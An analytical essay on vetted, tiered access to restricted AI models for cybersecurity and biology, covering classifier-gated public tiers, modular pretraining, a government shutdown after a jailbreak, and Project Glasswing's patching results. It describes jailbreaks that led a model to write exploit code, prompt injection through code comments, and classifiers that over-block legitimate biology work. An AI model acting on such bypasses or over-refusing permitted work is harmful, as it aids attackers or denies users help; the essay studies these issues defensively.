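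Documents can't show what someone will want next year, and an honest tester can later fall into debt or take a bribe. Vetting for skill also selects people who could do serious damage with a strong model, so a dishonest member may be far more dangerous than a dishonest amateur the programme kept out.

The size of each approved group therefore matters. Suppose that one approved user in a thousand misuses the model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one such user is

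1 − 0.999^*n*

If one user in 1,000 misused the model each year, the chance of at least one person doing so would be about 2.5% in a group of 25 and 7.2% in a group of 75. If 200 organisations each filled 25 places, about five of the 5,000 users would misuse the model every year. The rate is invented, but it shows why Anthropic caps the riskier tiers and why a provider cannot rely on admission checks alone. Checking each organisation more carefully would not remove this risk, since an honest company can employ a dishonest person.

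A court or security service may force even an honest organisation to hand over its access. When Anthropic reviews an application, it therefore considers whether anyone could compel the applicant in this way, and whether the capabilities might end up elsewhere. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Both companies try to cover the gap by monitoring members. By default, Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data and has people review the requests that its automatic systems flag. OpenAI lists monitoring, restrictions on approved use and signed legal statements among its controls. A provider can cut off a member who misuses the model and, unlike with an anonymous user, give the police a name. This should deter people with a career to lose, but it works less well against someone who plans to attack once and disappear.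 GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the test network in under a day, so an attack may be over before a reviewer reads the flag the next day.

The tiers are a sensible response to all this because they let a provider keep its strict check for the small number of people who ask for help that could do enormous harm if misused. As the example of the invented applicants showed, a strict check is worthwhile only in those cases. An attack on a power grid might do that much harm, but few ordinary security tasks could lead to anything close to it.

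### Access for biologists

In biology, too, a researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. A single misuse could do far more harm than most cyberattacks, and both companies have expanded access more slowly than in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's general models long refused much of this work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that its Fable models block professional biology and drug-development questions, and that the company was working with the US government on a way to give life scientists access to Mythos. By then it had enrolled the first participants. In early September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that enrolment in the programme would open soon. *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes this Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. Anthropic now says that life sciences researchers can apply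 to it for access to the advanced capabilities of Mythos 5.2.

The programme has moved from choosing participants to accepting applications, as the cybersecurity one did. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a CVP member with the highest tier of access is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

OpenAI offers vetted life-science organisations two routes to access. *Trusted access for biology research* describes a tier in which they can use the company's main models for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants supply details about themselves and their intended uses, so that OpenAI can tell well-governed laboratories from people "without a legitimate scientific need". The second route is to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 and, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*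 (2026), opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that organisations with business or enterprise agreements can request it and that laboratories at American universities have their own plan. As with Daybreak, a subscription alone does not give access.

OpenAI therefore offers individual bug hunters a way to get access but has no comparable tier for individual biologists. There is a reasonable case for this difference. Most biological research needs a laboratory, which usually belongs to an institution with safety rules and someone responsible for them. Requiring an institutional affiliation excludes fewer legitimate users in biology than it would in security, where people working from home do a great deal of good work. But it does exclude freelance scientists who design proteins on a computer and pay another company to make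 them.

### Missing figures

It is hard to say how well any of these programmes sorts people, because neither company appears to have published the number of applications, refusals or removals. OpenAI's "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams were a goal it announced in April, not a count of members. Anthropic selected the roughly 200 Glasswing partners, and nobody knows how many other organisations would have applied. Anthropic also said that demand for Red Team Access was high, but gave no number.

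Complaints give a rough idea of why people apply for vetted access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. This shows a need for vetted access but not how many of those defenders got it.

The companies could publish useful figures without helping anyone cheat. Anthropic already reports how many ordinary users appeal against bans and how many appeals succeed. For the CVP, it could report the number of applicants and refusals in each tier, and how many people it first refused but approved when they reapplied. That last figure would give a lower limit on wrongful refusals. The number of members removed for misuse would be harder to interpret, since a low count could mean either good vetting or poor monitoring, but outsiders currently have no count.

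## How one model is offered at several levels of capability

Vetting users achieves nothing if people who fail can get the same help from the public version. The public version therefore has to lack the risky capability, but training a separate large model for every tier would cost too much. AI developers and researchers have come up with four cheaper ways to give some users more capability than others.

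### Stricter classifiers for the public

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that both have the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing. They differ because classifiers check Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI models.

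When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. Software that uses the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has opted in to the same fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed as well as Mythos. Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because Opus was answering them.

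Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, released in September, describes a two-stage check for hacking. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that smaller share, and both results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

At first, Anthropic hid one of Fable's safeguards from users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that, according to the original system card, Fable would give worse answers to requests that would help build frontier AI models, without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it switched to a visible fallback two days after launch. A hidden safeguard makes it harder for an attacker to work out which requests trigger a classifier, but an honest user may rely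 on an answer that the provider has deliberately made worse.

This design is quick to adjust because a provider can retrain a classifier within weeks without changing the main model. Its weakness is that the full capability remains behind the classifier. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow one unlocks a particular behaviour, while a universal one would in effect turn Fable into Mythos. In a bug bounty before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

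The usefulness of a narrow jailbreak depends on what happens after a request is blocked. Suppose an attack takes 20 requests and each has a 50% chance of getting past the classifier. An attacker who could repeat blocked requests would need about 40 requests. If the provider closed the account at the first block, the attack would succeed only about one time in a million. Anthropic therefore required 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. Business customers disliked this, and in September Anthropic let eligible customers go without retention until it could offer a system that keeps the records in their own cloud storage.

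### A separately trained model

OpenAI took a different approach in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training. OpenAI says this training lowered the model's "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work. The training also added abilities such as binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) notes that the standard GPT-5.4 lacks these additions.

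The two tiers therefore differ partly in permission and partly in ability. Someone with a good jailbreak could get the ordinary GPT-5.4 to do things it would normally refuse, because training a model to refuse a task doesn't remove its ability to do it. But the jailbreak would not add skills that only GPT-5.4-Cyber learned, so an attacker would need access to that model to use them.

OpenAI has to train, test and run the extra model alongside the ordinary one, and repeat this for each new generation, as it has with GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. The permissive version is also designed to refuse fewer requests, so OpenAI depends more on knowing who is using it. OpenAI warned that access might come with limits on using the model without a record of requests being kept, especially for customers who reach it through another company's platform.

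### Finished results only

A provider can also give customers the results of a model's work without giving them direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic began running Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, on Mythos 5. The customer picks a repository to scan, and the tool returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix. A person has to approve every fix, and customers who want help applying one can use Claude Code with the models they already have. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit at any point. Anthropic is working with security companies on similar products.

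This design gives the benefits of a restricted model to organisations that the provider hasn't vetted for security work. Any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security.

Claude Security still leaves two gaps. First, a list of flaws is useful to an attacker. The product is meant for code that the customer owns, but thousands of companies run the same open-source libraries, so a flaw in one company's copy is usually in the others' too. Second, the model has to read the customer's code, so a customer who can't type a prompt might try to hide one in the code's comments. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its assigned task. A product with a narrow output is also easier to police than an open chat, because even a simple check could catch attack code where there should be a patch.

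### Removable modules

Each of these designs leaves the dangerous knowledge inside a model that the public uses, directly or indirectly. The surest way to keep it out is data filtering, which means removing all text on a subject before training. But a developer that wanted five combinations of abilities would have to train five models this way. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which gets nearly the same result from a single training run.

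A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains a block of parameters called an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core block in each layer and adds several small ones beside it, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of the combined block for an input *x* is

core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + *m*₃ × module₃(*x*) + *m*₄ × module₄(*x*)

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the subject of the text determines which parts learn from it:

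- **Text on a sensitive subject**, such as virology, runs through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from it. The core learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment, so that most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module.
- **General text** trains the core. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module is switched on as well, which teaches the core to work with or without it.

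When the model is in use, the provider sets each *m* according to the customer's approvals. Four modules allow 16 combinations. A user can't switch on a module with a cleverly worded request, because the setting isn't part of the model's input. An attacker would instead have to falsely obtain approval through the provider's account system.

Roland and colleagues measured success with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio is 1 for every capability the customer is allowed to use and 0 for all others.

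The first test used a model of 26 million parameters and two million children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics treated as "sensitive". GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. In one comparison, a removed topic scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Both scores are well above 0, probably because children's stories are so alike that a model trained on other topics can predict much of a story on the removed one.

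The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed nearly as well as filtering, with a fifth as much training. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering. A rival method, which trains a finished model to "unlearn" a subject, mostly failed the test because the knowledge came back.

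GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. Its average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which left the unlabelled virology papers in the general text. This could matter a great deal in practice, because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew, while performance on other subjects held up. The two largest sizes were each run only once. Commercial models are much larger, and the further training that turns them into assistants might undo some of the separation. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out an attack.

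GRAM's hardest problem is that some dangerous abilities may not be confined to one subject. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models, without explicit training for the task, could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell better than sophisticated models built for protein work. Their training data presumably included plenty of virology, so a module might have captured part of this ability. But skill at writing exploits probably depends heavily on general programming skill, which no developer would want to remove. GRAM looks more promising for subjects that depend on specialist facts than for hacking.

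### The safety margin

A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each request appears, and the provider blocks everything above a chosen line. Anthropic deliberately sets the line low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches more disguised attacks and makes small jailbreaks less serious. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the harmless requests in the margin and would need a much better technique to get anything dangerous.

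The safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic's figure is that less than 5% of sessions are blocked. If the blocks were spread evenly, someone who started 20 sessions a month would have up to a 64% chance of meeting at least one. In practice they depend on the subject, so a biologist might meet them in most sessions and a novelist might never meet one. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. People who wanted help understanding their symptoms or a lab result got an answer from the weaker model.

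An update in August cut these biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the rules used to train the classifier, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

The margin is easier to defend with a fallback than it would be with flat refusals. A user whose question about a blood test goes to Opus loses little, because Opus can explain blood tests well. The loss is greater on long, complex tasks, where Fable's lead over Opus is largest. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Waiting would have left biologists no better off and denied the model to everyone else. Launching with a wide margin was therefore the better choice, provided Anthropic then narrowed it.

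### The June export controls

Two days after Fable 5's public release, its classifiers caused a political crisis. Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called US government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

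Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic did not meet the deadline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. By about 10 p.m., nobody could use Fable.

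The government was reportedly concerned that the public model had given the researchers part of what Anthropic was supposed to reserve for Mythos users. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none of them surpassed Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Chinese access to Mythos was another possible concern, but Fortune (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the White House had not raised it in its talks with the company.

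Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier to block Amazon's technique, but the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect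 and address security risks". Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

### A public tier is only as separate as its classifier

Anthropic had the better case on the narrow question of harm. If weaker models could do the same work, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had reason to want this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, agreed after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report and that defenders need models to do what Fable had done. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, though she was free to disagree.

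The government's worry was still reasonable. Researchers had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on certain requests within days, and officials couldn't tell from that how far a more determined attacker might get. Only the classifiers and the model's trained refusals kept hundreds of millions of users from the abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic itself says that no provider can make these safeguards perfect. But the same was true on the day of the launch, and the government had not objected when Anthropic notified it several times about the launch. A narrow bypass was too weak as evidence of increased risk to justify closing the whole service.

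The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on what it adds to existing tools. A universal jailbreak would score high on the range of attacks it helps with, and might warrant a shutdown like the one in June.

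A provider should also use the first criterion to decide where to draw the line between tiers. Reserving a task for approved users achieves little if a weaker public model does it just as well. Anthropic's September tests compared the restricted Mythos models with Claude Opus 5, which is on general sale, in two exercises, one using about 830 starting points in open-source software and the other using known flaws in the Firefox browser.

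| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: found a flaw | 78.7% of trials | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Open-source software: took control of the program | 17 targets | 13 | 4 |
| Firefox: wrote a full working exploit | 98.0% of trials | 88.4% | 52.4% |

Opus 5 found flaws as often as the Mythos models but was much worse at turning them into attacks. Blocking the search for flaws therefore hindered defenders while denying attackers very little, but blocking exploits did deprive attackers of a real advantage.

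Anthropic therefore began letting any user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws on 1 September. The classifiers still block exploit writing, penetration testing and the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often than defenders. Partly because of this change, users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity classifiers. The change came less than three months after the government shut down Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable, over a bypass that mostly revealed software flaws.

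### A provider can enforce only what it can check

The June order applied to foreign nationals. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not itself require a general shutdown. Anthropic closed both models to everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

A provider can usually see a customer's billing address and rough location, but neither establishes citizenship. An Indian engineer in Seattle and her American colleague may share an employer, an office network and a company account. Even an identity document may not be enough, since an ordinary American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. Anthropic would have had to check passports for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the order took effect immediately.

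As a limit on foreign nationals, the shutdown had a targetedness ratio of 1 because it also excluded every American, including security teams that the government presumably wanted to help. The damage may also have outlasted the shutdown. Andrew Bloster, a research manager at the software security company Black Duck, told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on models that could vanish from the market.

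Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the first organisations to regain it were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic could restore access to a list of named organisations much more easily than it could check the nationality of the general public. The government had, in effect, replaced a distinction by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, with a distinction by organisation, which it could.

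Whether a company or a government sets an access limit, it is constrained by what the provider can check. A provider can immediately tell whether an account has paid or is on an approved list, but it can't easily tell whether a customer owns the code in their repository or whether a tester has permission for each job. If a rule depends on a fact the provider can't check, the provider has to take the user's word for it or shut everyone out.

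Companies could prepare for another such order by collecting users' nationality beforehand. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish it. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept Fable open to Americans in June, but every American user would have had to prove their citizenship first.

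## What the restricted release of Claude Mythos achieved

Project Glasswing was an attempt to buy time. Anthropic described its aim as giving defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a policy paper, calls it a differential access programme. Anthropic widened access in steps:

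| Date in 2026 | Who got what | Weeks since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join | 8 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked; partners get Mythos 5 | 9 |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security | 19 |
| 1 September | Anyone can search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1 | 21 |
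| 6 October | Vetted organisations and individuals can apply for Mythos models in three tiers | 26 |
| November | Approved users get Mythos 5.2 | About 31 |

Apart from some unauthorised use, only the partners had access to this class of model for nine weeks. They kept an advantage in security work after that, although they lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks because of the export controls in June.

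### When a head start helps

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only after someone has found it and reported it, the software's maintainers have written a patch, and users have installed the patch. Call the time these steps take *f* (finding), *v* (verifying and reporting), *r* (repairing) and *u* (updating). Let *L* be the lead, the time between defenders getting a model and attackers getting a comparable one. Defenders close the flaw in time when

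*f* + *v* + *r* + *u* < *L*

The benefit of the head start is then

(serious flaws closed in time with early access − serious flaws closed in time without it) × *a*

where *a* is the share of those extra flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used.

A model like Mythos Preview mostly shortens *f*, which helps little if the work piles up at a later step. If a volunteer project can repair ten flaws a month and the lead is seven months, it will repair 70 flaws whether the model finds 100 or 1,000. A longer list might help the volunteers choose the worst 70, but only if the severity ratings are reliable.

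### The partners' own software

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

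The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, and Anthropic gave no total for flaws fixed. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of flaws in their own products. There are signs that many partners fixed what they found. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of high and critical flaws entered in the CVE catalogue by 21 notable organisations using Mythos Preview was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A company usually publishes an entry about its own product once it has a fix, so the increase is indirect evidence of repairs.

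In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the customers were fixing their own code. But Claude Security was then running on Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so these repairs didn't depend on restricted access.

### Open-source software

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. If the rest of the 6,202 were similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

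Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers by then, and the maintainers had patched 75. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had already addressed part of this, saying that it was still early in the 90 days it normally gives maintainers before publishing a flaw, and that publishing details would endanger users who had no patch yet.

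Anthropic publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. When it later releases the full report, anyone can check the report against the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't rewrite a finding unnoticed. But outsiders can't judge from the ledger how serious the unpublished findings are.

Enough data now exists to estimate how fast the work moves at each step. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The later figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

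| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

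Some of the backlog doesn't need repairing, because not every candidate vulnerability is a real flaw. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. But sorting real flaws from false alarms also takes maintainers' time, and some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

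### Did maintainers fix 217 flaws or 629?

In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, published a much harsher count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had marked just 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the 7,349 findings in the ledger. Besides the 217 marked as fixed, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers, had yet to report 193, and had withdrawn 419. The other 1,654 were duplicates.

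Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the ledger with Anthropic's dashboard and found that they define fixes differently. The ledger's 217 are entries marked "fixed". The dashboard's 629 are findings for which a patch appeared after Anthropic reported them, whether or not the maintainer replied. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

The dashboard's count of 629 patches is probably more accurate than the ledger's 217. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed the mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. By November the dashboard had added 208 and the ledger only 15, which suggests that Anthropic was slow to update the status of ledger entries. Garrity's own count of 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic also suggests more than 217 repairs.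 But Anthropic relies partly on Claude to search for patches that maintainers don't announce, so the dashboard's count could contain errors too.

About 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers had a patch in November, which is still low but up from 6% in May. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates would be misleading, because nobody has checked most of them.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic counted some flaws twice. They don't show that other people found the flaws first, which is how VulnCheck interprets the rise in duplicates.

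VulnCheck's argument about quality is better supported. By November, reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had checked, but that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, and they had checked only about 17% of the candidates. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is an unusually hard test because it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, but its maintainer still had to read every report.

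Only serious flaws count in the sum. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. If the maintainers' share holds for all 629 patches, about 320 fixed serious flaws. If the share from May (75 of 97) holds instead, about 490 did. Either way, the measured benefit in open-source software after seven months was a few hundred fixes for serious flaws. The partners may have made several thousand more, but outsiders can't count them.

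Anthropic could probably have got more repairs by giving more of its support as cash. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for a model to write patches, which many partners use Mythos Preview to do, but not for a volunteer to review them. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, with patching as one of the main purposes.

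### How long was the lead?

The length of the lead depends on which ability attackers were missing. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), so an average leading model would have reached the same score around November. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

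Epoch AI found much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was a large improvement at finding flaws. Earlier models were already good at it, and a start-up called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Discoveries jumped in April and May, but so did spending. Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. As with the later Mythos models, the restriction mostly denied attackers help with exploits.

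OpenAI came close in the same month with GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI put two to three months ahead of trend. If OpenAI had then improved at the trend rate, it would have matched Mythos Preview in August or September. It had clearly caught up by 1 December, when the AI Security Institute published results showing that GPT-6 Astra had taken over a harder simulated network than those Mythos Preview took over in the spring.

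OpenAI's progress didn't necessarily end the lead, because OpenAI also blocks risky requests and vets users. An equally capable open-weight model would help attackers more because it would lack these controls. In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued that such models had already made restricting Mythos pointless.

Tests at the time didn't support this. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven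 months behind.

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates that model's announcement to 14 August. Counting back from then, it was about level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The lead over open models had therefore probably lasted at least six months by mid-October.

How much longer Mythos Preview's lead over open models lasts depends on whether they can copy a sudden jump as quickly as they copied gradual progress. If they stay six to seven months behind the best closed models, they will match Mythos Preview six to seven months after April. If they stay six to seven months behind the old trend, they will take 13 to 14 months, because Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend. AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict which will happen.

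| Basis for the estimate | Attackers get a comparable model | Lead from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Open models stay 6–7 months behind | October–November 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open models follow the earlier trend, 6–7 months behind | May–June 2027 | 13–14 months |
| Anthropic's forecast | By December 2026–June 2027 | 8–14 months |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and could release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had an interest in stressing urgency, but its range fits the other two estimates fairly well.

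If the lead ended at the start of November, maintainers had patched about 630 of the open-source flaws in time. If it lasts until June 2027 and they continue to patch three a day, they will have patched about 1,300, a quarter of the number Anthropic had already reported by November. Doubling the lead would therefore double the number of patches, but finding more candidate flaws would add almost none.

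### Patches that help attackers

A patch can also shorten the time defenders have. Firefox is open source, so its fixes become public before most users receive the update. An attacker can study a fix to find the flaw, then attack browsers that haven't been updated. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that it had used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits require only one click from the victim.

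An open model weaker than Mythos Preview can therefore already exploit flaws that someone else has found and fixed. This makes early repairs more valuable. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws by May, about three months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Today, a project that publishes the same fixes has to get its users to update much faster.

Anthropic is also shortening the time it keeps flaws secret. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual 90 days before publication to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, and says the 30-day deadline starts in 2027. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure presumably leaves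 out the many flaws that still had no patch, so a 30-day deadline may expose users of projects that can't patch flaws in time.

### The missing comparison

Calculating what early access achieved requires subtracting the repairs that would have happened without it, and nobody knows that number. If Anthropic had given defenders the same credits to use on Opus 4.7, they might have made a large share of the same discoveries, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws. They would also have had more false alarms to check, and checking was already a bottleneck. Some of Glasswing's results were probably due to the money and the coordination rather than the restricted model.

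The benefit of restricting Mythos Preview can't be measured, because no one can observe what attackers would have done if Anthropic had put it on general sale in April. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like it safely. GPT-5.5 went on sale in April without causing a catastrophe, but it was much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Given that gap, holding Mythos Preview back for nine weeks while building stronger safeguards was a sensible precaution.

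The value of *a*, the share of flaws that attackers would have used, is also uncertain. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful programme would also produce a low number, because maintainers would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

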